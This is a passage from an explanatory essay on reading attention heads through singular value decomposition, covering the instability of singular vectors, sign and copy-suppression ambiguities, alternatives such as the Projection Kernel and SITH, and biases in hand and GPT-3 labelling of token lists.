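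Some of that evidence comes from image models. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) applied the SVD to the QK matrices of models whose tokens are image patches. They treated each pair of singular vectors as two interacting features, one at the attending patch and one at the patch it attends to. To interpret a pair, they searched a standard image collection for the pictures that activated both vectors most strongly and marked the patches responsible. In one pair from the model DINO, animal faces attend to eyes, noses and mouths. In another, a fish or other object attends to the person holding it. These interpretations are better supported than ones based on a list of tokens read from the weights, because they come from running the model on data. However, the published examples don't show how many pairs are as clear.

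Pan and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to prefer singular vectors. Multiplying the query weights by an invertible matrix and the key weights by a matching inverse changes the individual query and key coordinates, but not the attention scores or the singular vectors of the product of the two weight matrices. The same argument applies to the OV matrix, where such a change would alter all 64 of the pairs that Dar and colleagues read directly from the value and output weights. Singular vectors therefore don't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The same is true of any other decomposition of the whole product, such as one into eigenvectors, so the argument doesn't show that singular vectors are features.

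### From QK matrices to OV matrices

All of this evidence concerns QK matrices, while most head labels come from OV matrices. Pan and colleagues left the value matrix to future work. This is awkward for the labelling method because the QK singular vectors have the best theoretical support, but Millidge and Black found their token lists harder to read than the OV lists.

Similar algebra does give a result for an idealised OV matrix. Suppose a head should write a feature y₁ in proportion to the strength of x₁ in its input and ignore every other feature. If the feature strengths are uncorrelated and equally variable, the least-squares solution is

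W_OV = y₁ (Σ_X⁻¹ x₁)ᵀ

The read direction has the same tilt as before, but the write direction is exactly y₁. In this simple case, the top tokens of the write direction would describe the feature correctly, and only the list for the read direction would be inaccurate. Whether real heads resemble this case is unknown, and the result doesn't hold in general when the head writes more than one thing.

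### Singular values that are equal or close

If two singular values are equal, the matrix doesn't determine their singular vectors. For example, an OV matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 3) multiplies every input by 3. One valid SVD of this matrix uses (1, 0) and (0, 1) as both its read and its write directions, and another uses (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6).

The choice of SVD greatly changes the labels. Suppose fire words lie along (1, 0) and city names along (0, 1). The first SVD gives one list of fire words and one list of cities. In the second, the vector (0.6, 0.8) gives city names a score of 0.8 and fire words 0.6, so its list mixes the two, while (0.8, −0.6) puts them at opposite ends. Both SVDs describe the same head, which determines only the plane containing the two vectors.

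When two singular values are close but not equal, a small change to the matrix can rotate their singular vectors a lot. For example, the matrix with rows (3.07, 0) and (0, 3) has singular vectors along the two axes. Changing both zeros to 0.12 rotates the first singular vector by about 37 degrees, to (0.8, 0.6). If the first entry were 6 instead of 3.07, the same change would rotate it by only about 2 degrees.

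A commenter raised this problem under Millidge and Black's 2022 post. In the post's plot for an OV matrix, nearly all the singular values seemed to be either about 10 or about 0. If so, the vectors with values near 10 would be thoroughly mixed together, and only the space they span would be meaningful. Millidge and Black accepted the mathematical point but replied that the plot was misleading, because the drop to almost zero after the 64th value dominated the logarithmic scale. When they replotted the values without the zeros, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none seemed close enough to its neighbours to cause the instability. They added that the pattern was very consistent across heads.

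The reply rules out the extreme case, but the gaps may still be narrow. If the largest value is about 10, as the commenter's reading suggests, and the 64 values fall exponentially to 0.6, each is about 4% smaller than the one before, compared with a little over 2% in the fragile example above. In absolute terms, the gaps also shrink from about 0.4 at the top to less than 0.03 at the bottom, so the same small change in the weights would disturb the weakest vectors most. An analyst could check this by adding a little noise to the matrix, or by using a copy saved slightly earlier in training, and seeing whether the lists change. The toy model doesn't settle the question because, in its runs with several pairs, Franco and colleagues gave each pair a different target score, which kept the singular values apart.

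### Right angles and the limit of 64

Even with well-separated singular values, the SVD can return directions that match no feature, because it has to return right angles. Suppose a head writes (1, 0), meaning "country", for one kind of input and (0.6, 0.8), meaning "city", for another. The two inputs are at right angles and equally strong, so the OV matrix has rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). The two written features have a cosine of 0.6, as one might expect of related meanings. The SVD gives:

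| Write direction | Singular value | Cosine with "country" | Cosine with "city" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.89, 0.45) | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| (0.45, −0.89) | 0.63 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

The first write direction lies halfway between the two features, and the second runs along the difference between them. Neither is a unit the head computes with, because when the input calls for a country, both terms are active and add up to exactly (1, 0). An analyst who read the two token lists would see a mixture of countries and cities in the first and a contrast between them in the second. "Geography" would be a fair label for the whole head, but a label for either vector would describe a direction the head never writes alone.

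Millidge and Black found a singular vector with fire words at one end and ice words at the other. The SVD can produce such a contrast from two separate, overlapping features, and may have done so here, so the vector is weak evidence that the model itself has a fire–ice axis.

In the toy model, the features avoided the problem by becoming orthogonal, which was possible because only one head used them. In a real model, all the heads and MLPs share one residual stream, and an arrangement that suits one head may not suit the others. Franco and colleagues list how several heads behave together as an open question.

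The limit of 64 terms is a separate problem, because a head may use more than 64 features. Franco and colleagues tested this by giving a head limited to five terms up to ten pairs of features. The pairs with the highest target scores still got a singular vector each, and the remaining pairs all shared the weakest one. The head couldn't distinguish the pairs that shared a vector, and could respond to the destination feature of one together with the source feature of another. If OV matrices behave the same way, labels for the strongest vectors would be the most trustworthy, and the last few lists would mix tokens from several features. Millidge and Black's impression that lists for heads get worse after about 30 vectors is compatible with this, but could have other explanations.

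Franco and colleagues also allow for features that take up more than one dimension, in a space spanned by a few singular vectors. No single list of top tokens would describe such a feature.

### Singular value and actual use

Analysts usually read singular vectors in order of singular value, and it is easy to treat that order as a ranking of importance. The inputs can reverse that ranking. If a term has a singular value of 10 and its read direction typically has a dot product of 0.2 with the input, it writes 2 units. A term with a singular value of 2 and a typical dot product of 3 writes 6. More generally,

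average squared amount written = s² × average of (r·x)²

for inputs that receive the head's full attention. Singular values rank the terms by use only if the second factor is about the same for all of them, which is true when inputs are spread evenly in all directions. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira make a related point in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, where they note that the vectors inside transformers are not spread evenly.

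Franco and colleagues found that in Pythia, the largest contributions to relative attention often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values. An analyst who read only the top 10 or 20 singular vectors of those QK matrices would have missed the ones that mattered for the prompt being studied. Pan and colleagues weighted each pair by its singular value when averaging over a head, assuming that larger values have more influence. The Pythia result suggests that this assumption needs checking for each model.

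Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) provide larger-scale evidence in *Small Singular Values Matter*. They compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama with the range that random matrix theory predicts for a large random matrix. Values outside that range suggest that training has changed the matrix. They then compared each input-side singular vector with the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary. In several MLP matrices, both the largest and the smallest singular values fell outside the random range, and the vectors at both ends matched main input directions. In BERT's tenth layer, the cosines at both ends exceeded 0.5 in 768 dimensions.

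The researchers also removed one tenth of the singular values at a time from all of Pythia's matrices of one type, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing tenths from the middle. In BERT, the effect depended on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning made almost no difference to the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards caused a sharp drop. *Small Singular Values Matter*, the version presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, reports that the smallest tenth could be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

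These results apply to attention heads only in part. For the query, key and value matrices of Pythia, the damage became smaller further down the spectrum, which is roughly what the usual reading order assumes. The attention output matrices stayed close to random, and removing most of their singular values had little effect. Staats and colleagues also decomposed the weights of all heads in a layer together, so the singular vectors they studied are not those of any single head's OV matrix. The study shows that a small singular value can belong to an important direction, but finding out whether this happens in a particular head's OV matrix requires measuring the dot products on real text.

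### Reading the whole subspace

One reply to these problems is to stop reading single vectors. The 64 write directions of a head span a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and that subspace stays the same however one rotates the vectors within it. Yamagiwa and colleagues compare heads by how far such subspaces overlap. They find the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, then the next smallest at right angles to the first pair, and so on, up to 64 angles. The Projection Kernel is the sum of the squared cosines:

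PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

The measure is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. If two heads share exactly 10 directions and the rest are at right angles, it is 10. For random subspaces in GPT-2 small, the paper's formula gives an average of about 5.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so even modest overlaps stand out. The measure doesn't use singular values, unlike the earlier Composition Score of Elhage and colleagues, which gives more weight to directions with large singular values.

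Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the Projection Kernel on 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, chosen because their roles are known, mostly from a task like the Simon and Andrew prompt. They ranked pairs of heads by overlap and checked whether the known heads were near the top. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one would score roughly 0.25, the Projection Kernel averaged 0.395 and the Composition Score 0.265. The Projection Kernel did best when comparing what one head writes with what a later head reads to decide where to attend. For what a later head reads through its value weights, it scored 0.289, below the 0.428 of a general measure of matrix similarity. The Projection Kernel also had the highest average in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

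The same idea gives a single top-token list for each head. Yamagiwa and colleagues subtract the average unembedding vector from each token's vector, scale the result to length 1, and measure how much of that length lies inside the head's subspace. In the middle and late layers of GPT-2 small, many lists were fairly easy to interpret. The list for head 6 in layer 10 had many tokens related to politics, the one for head 4 in layer 9 had personal pronouns, and the one for head 5 in layer 8 had punctuation such as question and exclamation marks. The lists for early layers were harder to interpret, as are the early-layer lists from singular vectors.

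This list doesn't depend on rotation, sign or the order of singular values, but it loses information. The length of a projection is never negative, so a token that a head suppresses can rank as high as one it promotes. In the earlier five-token SVD example, a simplified version of the list without the subtraction gives "flame" 1.00, "fire" 0.99, "ice" 0.84, "river" 0.82 and "the" 0.14. "Fire" and "ice" both score highly, although the strongest term pushes them in opposite directions. The list also gives equal weight to directions the head uses constantly and directions it hardly uses, and it doesn't connect what the head writes to the input that prompts it.

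Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to infer a head's function from these tokens. For the politics head, they say it isn't obvious that the head makes political words more likely. They tried to check such cases by running the model on a large collection of web text and adding up the token probabilities implied by each head's output. Most of the contexts were unrelated to the head's top tokens, and the results had no meaningful interpretation.

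## What a list of top tokens leaves out

A singular vector's top-token list can misrepresent a feature even if the vector matches that feature exactly. The ranking depends on the lengths of the token vectors as well as their directions, and it doesn't show whether the head promotes or suppresses what it reads. The list is also less reliable for early heads, which mostly write for later layers rather than the output vocabulary, and for heads that don't have a topic.

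### Long and short token vectors

For a write direction of length 1, a token's score is

score = length of the token's vector × cosine of the angle between the two vectors

so a token can rank high because it aligns with the direction or because its vector is long. Take the direction (1, 0). A token at (1, 0) has a score of 1 and a cosine of 1. A token at (1.5, 4) has a score of 1.5 and ranks above it, although its cosine is only about 0.35 and most of its vector points elsewhere.

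The model uses dot products, so the score is the better guide to which tokens gain most when the head writes along this direction. Cosine is better for working out what the direction represents, because a token with a very long vector will appear near the top or bottom of many lists ranked by score, and its presence in any one of them is weak evidence about that direction.

In Molina's ranking, rare tokens in GPT-2 tend to have long vectors and common ones short vectors. This may help explain why first singular vectors so often have rare tokens at one end and common ones at the other. Suppose every token has a cosine of 0.5 with a write direction, as could happen if all the token vectors share a large component. A rare token of length 4 then scores 2 and a common token of length 2 scores 1, so rare tokens fill the top of the list. Reversing the direction's sign changes the scores to −2 and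 −1, so common tokens fill the top. The two lists look like a contrast between rare and common words, even though the direction has the same cosine with both groups.

Such a vector is still not noise. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, and each unit written along this direction raises the rare token's score by 1 relative to the common token's. The head therefore makes rare tokens more likely, but no topic label describes that effect.

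Millidge and Black thought the first singular vector of head 3 in layer 22 listed the least frequent tokens. A reader later spotted two extremely rare tokens in the list, "GoldMagikarp" and "Skydragon". How an analyst treats such lists affects how many vectors count as readable. In the hand count, the first vector of each MLP matrix was usually uninterpretable. The GPT-3 count didn't show this dip, and Millidge and Black call the difference a major inconsistency. The prompt they gave GPT-3 may be part of the reason. One of its examples paired a list of 15 very common tokens, including "the", "and" and several punctuation marks, with the answer that most of these words are prepositions, although only five are.

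### Copying or suppressing

Reversing both vectors of a pair leaves the matrix unchanged, so a careful analyst will read the tokens at both ends of a write direction. But the analyst still can't tell from those tokens alone whether the head copies what it reads or suppresses it.

Let d be a direction of length 1 with fire words at its positive end and ice words at its negative end. A head that copies this direction has the OV matrix s d dᵀ, so for an input x it writes s(d·x)d. A head that suppresses it has the matrix −s d dᵀ and writes −s(d·x)d. Singular values can't be negative, so the SVD moves the minus sign into one of the vectors:

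copying: s (d)(d)ᵀ, with read direction d and write direction d

suppressing: s (−d)(d)ᵀ, with read direction d and write direction −d

The copying head and the suppressing head have the same two write-side lists, the top tokens of d and the top tokens of −d. The lists come in opposite orders, but the order means nothing because the overall sign is arbitrary. An analyst who looked only at the write side would call both heads "fire heads", even though after attending to "fire", the copying head raises the score of "flame" and the suppressing head lowers it.

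The paired reading tells them apart. The dot product r·w is 1 for the copying head and −1 for the suppressing head, and it stays the same when both vectors change sign. In a real head the values lie anywhere between these extremes, and a value near zero means that the term turns one thing into something unrelated. Adding up the dot products, each multiplied by its singular value, gives the sum of the OV matrix's eigenvalues:

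s₁(w₁·r₁) + s₂(w₂·r₂) + … + sₖ(wₖ·rₖ) = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ

Elhage and colleagues similarly look for copying heads by checking whether the eigenvalues of a head's token-to-token table are mostly positive. Because this check summarizes the whole head, it can miss that the head may copy some directions and suppress others.

*Copy Suppression* (2023), by Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and colleagues, describes a well-studied suppressing head in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7). When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers may predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" in the text and lowers the token's score, which helps make "war" the top prediction.

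McDougall and colleagues found the suppression in the head's weights as well as in its behaviour. They passed each token's embedding through the first MLP and then through the head's OV matrix. For about 85% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. A topic label would leave out both the negative sign and the condition that the model must already be predicting the word.

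Even with both lists, an analyst may not be able to tell whether a head suppresses what it reads or adds something new. In one CLIP head that Gentile and colleagues examined, the strongest pair of singular vectors reads "women" and writes "men". In another, a pair reads "yellow" and writes "blue". If the "men" direction points roughly opposite to the "women" direction, the pair suppresses what it reads. If the two directions are unrelated, the pair adds something new. Their dot product, which takes one line of code to compute, would distinguish these cases.

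### Directions meant for later layers

A head in an early layer writes to the residual stream, which many other components read before the unembedding does. The head's direct effect on token scores may be a small part of its total effect, or may even be opposite to it.

Suppose an early head writes the direction w = (1, 0), "fire" has the unembedding vector (1, 0) and "river" has (0, 1). The top-token list for w begins with "fire". Now suppose a later MLP responds to w by adding (−1, 2). The stream ends up with (0, 2), so "river" gains 2 and "fire" gains nothing. More generally,

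change in token scores ≈ U(w + Jw)

where U is the unembedding and Jw is what all the later layers add in response to w. A top-token list keeps Uw and leaves out UJw. In the last layer, the only missing part is what the final MLP adds. In an early layer, the missing part comes from most of the model. It also varies from text to text, because the later layers aren't linear, so no single list could be right for every input.

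This fits the fact that lists from early layers are hard to read. Millidge and Black found some early directions with a clear theme, but many of these concerned word forms: adverbs ending in "-ly", pronouns, numbers, or pieces of words that the tokeniser had split. Others were loose clusters, such as words that tend to occur in news or sports articles. An unreadable early list could mean that the head has no simple function, or that it writes information the output vocabulary can't express, and the list alone isn't enough to tell which.

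Token lists can be unreadable even in late layers. Millidge later remarked that directions in GPT-2's final block often suddenly looked odd or meaningless, although the output vocabulary should fit best there. For Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, Manvi and Tajreen found that token lists predicted a direction's effect best in the last layer. These findings are compatible, because a list can predict an effect accurately without having a theme that a person recognises.

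Millidge and Black also found a loss that isn't specific to early layers. When they used their search tool to turn the top tokens of a known singular vector back into a vector, the result had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the original. This is far above chance, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.03 in absolute value, but it means that only a quarter of the singular vector's squared length lies along the recovered direction. Many quite different directions would match the list equally well. They did not know the cause and thought that a better measure of similarity might help.

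Later work has tried to correct the projection onto the vocabulary. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues trained a matrix and a constant vector for each layer, which convert the residual stream at that layer into a form suited to the final unembedding. They were trained to make the resulting predictions match the model's final predictions. Belrose and colleagues found this more reliable than applying the unembedding directly. An analyst could multiply a write direction by the matrix for its layer before listing its tokens.

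Using a trained translation would give up one of the method's attractions, which is that it needs no text. It could also introduce a new error, because training rewards any translation that predicts the final output. A direction could then get a list of words that tend to follow it in text, even if the model doesn't use the direction to produce them.

### Heads without a topic

Some heads do the same thing whatever the words are. A previous-token head attends to the position just before the current one. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and copies it. If a text contains "Kofi Annan" and then "Kofi" again, the head attends to "Annan" and raises its score, as it would with two nonsense words.

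An ideal copying head might have an OV matrix that multiplies every vector in a 64-dimensional subspace by the same number. The SVD still produces a top-token list for every term of this head, but all its singular values are equal, so the choice of write directions within the subspace is arbitrary. Some of those directions may give readable lists, because words on the same topic tend to have similar vectors. If one list is full of weather words, the label "weather" fits that direction but is misleading for the head, which copies weather words no more readily than any others. Molina's label for head 11 in layer 11, "identity", describes this kind of function better than a topic would.

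The QK matrix presents a greater difficulty. Millidge and Black blamed syntax and position for their unreadable QK lists, and the arithmetic shows why these are hard to read as words. In GPT-2, the vector at each position starts as the sum of a token vector t and a position vector p. Leaving aside what the earlier layers add, the attention score of destination i for source j is a sum of four parts:

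tᵢᵀ W_QK tⱼ + tᵢᵀ W_QK pⱼ + pᵢᵀ W_QK tⱼ + pᵢᵀ W_QK pⱼ

In a previous-token head, attention scores have to depend mainly on the tokens' positions, so the strongest singular vectors should lie mostly in the span of the position vectors. Their dot products with token vectors are then incidental. Ranking some 50,000 tokens by these dot products still produces a top 15, but the list isn't evidence of what the head attends to.

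Top-token lists have a different problem with induction heads. At each source position, an induction head uses information about the preceding token, which an earlier previous-token head has written there through its OV matrix, W_prev. A preceding token with the vector e therefore appears at the source as W_prev e, which generally points in a different direction from e. Ranking the vocabulary by v·e, where v is the source-side singular vector, uses the wrong vectors, and v·(W_prev e) would be closer to what the head reads. Even with this correction, the lists would show only that the head matches each token with itself, which is a relation between positions that applies to the whole vocabulary.

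The OV matrix alone can mislead, as it does in a small transformer trained to predict single characters in Nietzsche's writings. In the head with the strongest tendency to copy, attending to a quotation mark raises the score of another quotation mark more than attending to any other character raises its own. Attending to an opening bracket raises the score of a closing one. Someone looking only at these weights might conclude that the head handles paired punctuation.

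On test sentences, the head behaved differently from what its top tokens suggested. It mostly attended to the character that followed an earlier copy of the current one, so it was an induction head. With brackets, it tended to attend to the latest one, whether or not that bracket still needed closing. The tests used only a handful of handwritten sentences, so they are suggestive, not conclusive. Still, they show how an accurate description of what a head would write can lead readers to infer the wrong function.

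### Reading the full token-to-token map

One response to these problems is to skip the singular vectors and compute a score for every pair of tokens. This worked well for head 5 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small, nicknamed the "self-hating" head. The head attends from a word to other words of the same kind, such as from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", or from "red" to "green" and "blue". But it doesn't attend from "red" to another "red", and if the text contains no related word, it attends to the first position. An earlier survey of every head in GPT-2 small had described it only as "Succession or pairs related behavior".

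The researchers first ran the model on shuffled words from several categories, such as colours, animals and numbers. They replaced each input to the head with its average and measured how much the pattern suffered. The position vectors and the previous layer's attention hardly mattered. The head needed only the token embeddings and what the first MLP added to them. This allowed them to calculate one vector for each token,

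e′ = e + MLP₀(e)

and then the attention score for any pair of tokens, x′ᵀ W_QK y′. In the resulting map, scores were high within each category but low where a word met itself. The top ten matches for "red" included several spellings of "green" and "blue" but no form of "red".

Top-token lists for this head's singular vectors might well have shown colours and animals, and an analyst could have called it a "category head". To explain why words avoid themselves, the researchers split the QK matrix into a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part. The skew-symmetric part always contributes zero when a vector meets itself. The symmetric part has eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors p, and gives a token's score for itself as

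x′ᵀ W_sym x′ = Σᵢ λᵢ (pᵢ·x′)²

A negative eigenvalue lowers this score. Suppose "cat" and "dog" each have one unit along a shared animal direction with eigenvalue 2, and one unit along a direction of their own with eigenvalue −1.5. The score between "cat" and "dog" is 2, because their individual directions don't overlap. The score between "cat" and "cat" is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A word with no component along any of these directions scores 0 with both.

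The same sign problem appears in the SVD of a symmetric matrix, where an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue becomes a pair of singular vectors that point in opposite directions, like the read and write directions of a suppressing head. The lists of top tokens would contain the right words, but only comparing the signs of the two vectors would show the suppression.

The researchers counted 33 negative eigenvalues out of 64 and took this as a structural basis for the behaviour. The count is weak evidence because the symmetric part, which combines the matrix with its transpose, has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues for almost any head of this size. The researchers ran a better test by rescaling the negative eigenvalues and recomputing the map. Setting them to zero or making them positive raised the scores of words with themselves and left the categories intact.

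The full map is far too large to read in full, so the researchers clustered only the 3,000 main English tokens. It also assumes that the token alone determines the head's input. This was nearly true in layer 1, but in later layers the same token can have very different input vectors depending on its context.

### Replacing the list with a sum of concepts

Gentile and colleagues also use singular vectors, but their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), describes each one as a weighted sum of a few concepts from a dictionary. CLIP suits this approach because it places images and text in a shared space and its text encoder can turn any phrase into a vector. The dictionary can therefore contain phrases such as "mint green" as well as single words.

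A list of top tokens can leave out part of what a direction represents. If a direction stands for "a red apple" and the dictionary has only "red" and "apple", the closest match gives half the meaning. A longer list may not help, because the next entries are often near-synonyms of the first. Suppose the direction is (0.8, 0.6), and the dictionary contains "red" at (1, 0), "scarlet" at (0.96, 0.28) and "apple" at (0, 1). Their dot products with the direction are 0.8, 0.94 and 0.6, so a list of the top two tokens contains "scarlet" and "red" but not "apple".

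SITH instead uses an algorithm called COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit). It picks the concept that best matches the vector, subtracts the part that concept explains, and looks for a concept that matches the remainder. After each choice, it recalculates all the weights, which can't be negative. In the example, "scarlet" leaves a remainder of about (−0.10, 0.34), which "apple" fits much better than "red" does. The final sum, 0.83 × "scarlet" + 0.37 × "apple", reproduces the direction to within rounding.

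Ordinary matching pursuit chooses each concept only for its fit with the remainder, so the result can be a set of unrelated phrases. COMP adds a reward for coherence:

score of a concept = fit with the remainder + λ × average similarity to the concepts already chosen

With λ = 0.3, a value Gentile and colleagues often use, "apple" still wins in the example, by 0.42 to 0.19. With λ above about 0.64, "red" would win, and the description would again be coherent but incomplete.

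The method was tested on the last four layers of a 24-layer CLIP model, using ConceptNet, a dictionary of about 1.35 million concepts. Fidelity was the cosine between a singular vector and its reconstruction, and GPT-5-mini rated the coherence of each set of concepts from 1 to 5. A plain list of the closest concepts was highly coherent, but its fidelity was poor and barely improved as the list grew from 5 to 50 concepts. Ordinary matching pursuit had high fidelity but produced less coherent sets, and COMP came between the two. The plain list's poor fidelity is the most important result for anyone reading top-token lists. Nearest neighbours tend to look coherent because they resemble one another, so a coherent list is not necessarily complete.

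Gentile and colleagues plot both scores but don't print the values. In the plot comparing dictionaries, which averages over the four layers, the fidelity axis ends at 0.6. This suggests that even sums of 50 concepts leave more than half of a typical vector's squared length unexplained. The authors think some vectors also contain information that no concept describes. They compare only methods with methods and dictionaries with dictionaries, so the scores don't show how well COMP would fit a meaningless direction. COMP can choose from more than a million concepts, so it would probably find a partial fit for almost any vector.

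Other tests support the descriptions more directly. When the researchers replaced the last layer's singular vectors with their reconstructions, CLIP classified images almost as accurately as before. They also found the images closest to each singular vector in a large photo collection and used a vision model to compare them with the descriptions. The images generally matched, most clearly in the last layer.

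The descriptions also helped the researchers decide what to remove from the model. The Waterbirds test shows birds against backgrounds that don't match their natural habitats, which misleads a classifier that relies on scenery. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini the concept sets for all 4,096 singular vectors in the four layers, then set the singular values to zero for vectors related to backgrounds or locations.

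| Change to CLIP | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Remove the same number of terms at random | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Remove whole heads labelled by TextSpan | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Remove terms chosen with SITH | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The descriptions carry information, since removing random terms made the model slightly worse. But TextSpan, an older method that gives each head a single description based on its outputs for many images, achieved most of the gain. Labelling individual vectors added 2.6 points on the worst group.

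A second edit, aimed at violent, sexual and other unsafe content, had much less effect. In a test where a search should return safe results even for unsafe queries, the score for unsafe images rose from 38.9 to 40.4, and for unsafe text from 29.3 to 29.5. A model trained for this purpose scored 62.3 and 46.3. The labels may have missed many of the relevant directions, or the unsafe content may also pass through parts of the model that the edit didn't change.

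SITH doesn't solve every problem with top-token lists. Among the four layers, fidelity and coherence were lower in the earlier ones. Gentile and colleagues suggest that the dictionary has too few low-level visual concepts for those layers, and that CLIP's final projection, which they use to reach the shared space, fits them less well. The projection step also subtracts an average computed from millions of images, so the method needs some data, although they call it data-free.

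The sign of a singular vector is still a problem. The SVD may return either a vector or its negative, and the two get different descriptions because the weights can't be negative. Reading only the returned vector's description leaves out the other end, just as a one-sided list of tokens does.

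## How selection and expectation shape a label

Two people can run the same decomposition and publish different accounts of a head, because each must decide which token lists to show and what they mean. Selective reporting is showing only the lists that are easy to interpret. Confirmation bias is reading a list with an expected label in mind, so that the tokens that fit stand out and the others look like noise.

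Selective reporting and confirmation bias can each occur without the other. An analyst who prints every list for a head and calls them all geographical may still have misread most of them. Another analyst might read each list with an open mind but print only the best six, which misleads readers about how common such lists are. Publishing more lists therefore corrects selective reporting but does little about confirmation bias.

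*On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes a related habit called HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. A researcher fits a hypothesis to an interesting finding, then reports both as if the hypothesis had come first. Labelling from top tokens always starts with the finding, because the analyst has to read the list before naming it. This is harmless if the analyst treats the label as a guess, but it is an error to then cite the same list as evidence that the guess is right.

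### How many lists there are to choose from

GPT-2 medium has 384 heads. Each OV matrix has 64 write directions, and each direction has two ends, so the number of write-side lists is

384 × 64 × 2 = 49,152

Suppose that 1% of the token lists looked coherent by chance. The 1% is only an illustration, and measuring the real rate would require a comparison with random directions. At that rate, an analyst would have about 490 coherent lists to show that reflected nothing the model had learned.

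A whole head with a theme is less likely to arise by chance than a single coherent list. If the lists were independent, about 72% of heads would have at least one coherent list, but only about four of the 384 would have five or more, and the coherent lists in those heads would usually be about unrelated things. In head 10 of layer 22, Millidge and Black found six consecutive vectors whose lists were about writing, recordings, reading and social media. Picking the best of 384 heads is unlikely to explain that, unless the theme is so broad that almost any coherent list would fit it.

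In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because they ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar problems, along with some that correcting for the number of tests wouldn't fix. The simplest correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. With 49,152 lists and an error rate of 5%, each list would have to pass a test that a meaningless list passes about once in a million times. But reading a list doesn't produce an error rate, so this correction can't be used until someone measures how often people find themes in meaningless lists.

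Selection matters less when readable lists are common. If 70% of a head's lists have a clear theme, a reader who sees only those isn't badly misled. Judging how much selection matters therefore depends heavily on how Millidge and Black arrived at their counts, even though those counts covered MLPs, not heads.

### Where judgement entered the hand count

Millidge and Black accept a direction when about 70 to 80% of its tokens fit one theme, a threshold they call subjective. In a list of 15 tokens, that is 11 or 12, but the reader decides which ones fit.

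The decision can be close, as with one list in the prompts written for GPT-3. It contains "balloon" in three forms, "Wind" twice, "feather", "flying", "Wings", "Winged" and "FAA" (the US aviation regulator), plus "egg", "ray", "ream" and two copies of "Render". The prompt gives "no shared semantic meaning" as the correct answer, although ten of the 15 tokens (67%) relate to flight. A reader who thinks of birds and also counts "egg" gets 11 (73%), which is enough for the list to pass.

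Millidge and Black leaned toward rejecting a direction when its interpretation was unclear, which happened most often in early layers. They also rejected directions that clearly mixed several topics. Both rules lower the overall share of directions counted as interpretable. The first rule probably also makes the rise in readability from early to late layers look steeper than it would under a more generous rule.

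The researchers did the rating themselves, knowing that the lists came from a trained model, and they describe no step that hid a list's layer or rank. This may help explain why their hand count disagrees with their GPT-3 count. In the hand count, readability dipped at the first singular vector and fell again at later ranks, whereas in the GPT-3 count it stayed at roughly 70 to 80% throughout. They say they had expected the first vector to be unreadable, so their expectations could have shaped the hand count.

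There are other explanations. The two counts covered different sets of MLP matrices. GPT-3 may also have rated weak lists too highly. Rating the same lists again in shuffled order, with the ranks hidden, would help separate these possibilities.

### GPT-3 as the labeller

A list's layer or rank can't affect the label from an automated labeller given only the tokens. But the prompt for the labeller Millidge and Black built introduced other expectations.

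When first asked for the theme of a list of tokens without any examples, GPT-3 sometimes gave surprisingly good answers, but in too many formats to process. Adding worked examples helped, but the results depended heavily on which ones were used. If most of the examples had a theme, GPT-3 gave themes to lists that plainly had none. If most had no theme, it called every list uninterpretable. It also tended to label other lists "fire" when the prompt included an example about fire. Adding a single example could make the answers much worse. Sampling several answers and picking the best didn't help, because GPT-3 gave answers with high certainty even when they were clearly wrong.

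The final prompt presented the task as a verbal aptitude test. Its published version has six worked examples, four of them lists with no shared meaning, to counteract the labeller's tendency to invent themes. The researchers then added a second prompt, the verifier, in which GPT-3 checked the proposed label against the list. A direction counted as interpretable only if the labeller proposed a theme and the verifier accepted it.

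The verifier rejected many invented themes, but also some sensible ones. Millidge and Black thought that the combined procedure probably still labeled too many directions as interpretable. This may be partly because the verifier sees the label before it judges the list. A person who has just read "most of these words relate to animals" will look for animals, and such a suggestion can also affect a language model's answer.

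The researchers also had no correct answers to test against. They found their own labels often debatable, and sometimes preferred GPT-3's. So they judged each prompt by checking its answers on lists they already knew. This was reasonable, but it means the people who did the hand count also adjusted the labeller until its output looked right to them. The hand count and the labeller's count agree on 70 to 80%, which is weaker evidence than if the two had been independent.

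*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers disclose how many versions of a prompt they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results influenced their final hypotheses. Millidge and Black are unusually open about what went wrong with their prompts, but they don't say how many versions they tried or how much the share of readable directions varied between them. That range would show how much the share they report depends on the prompt.

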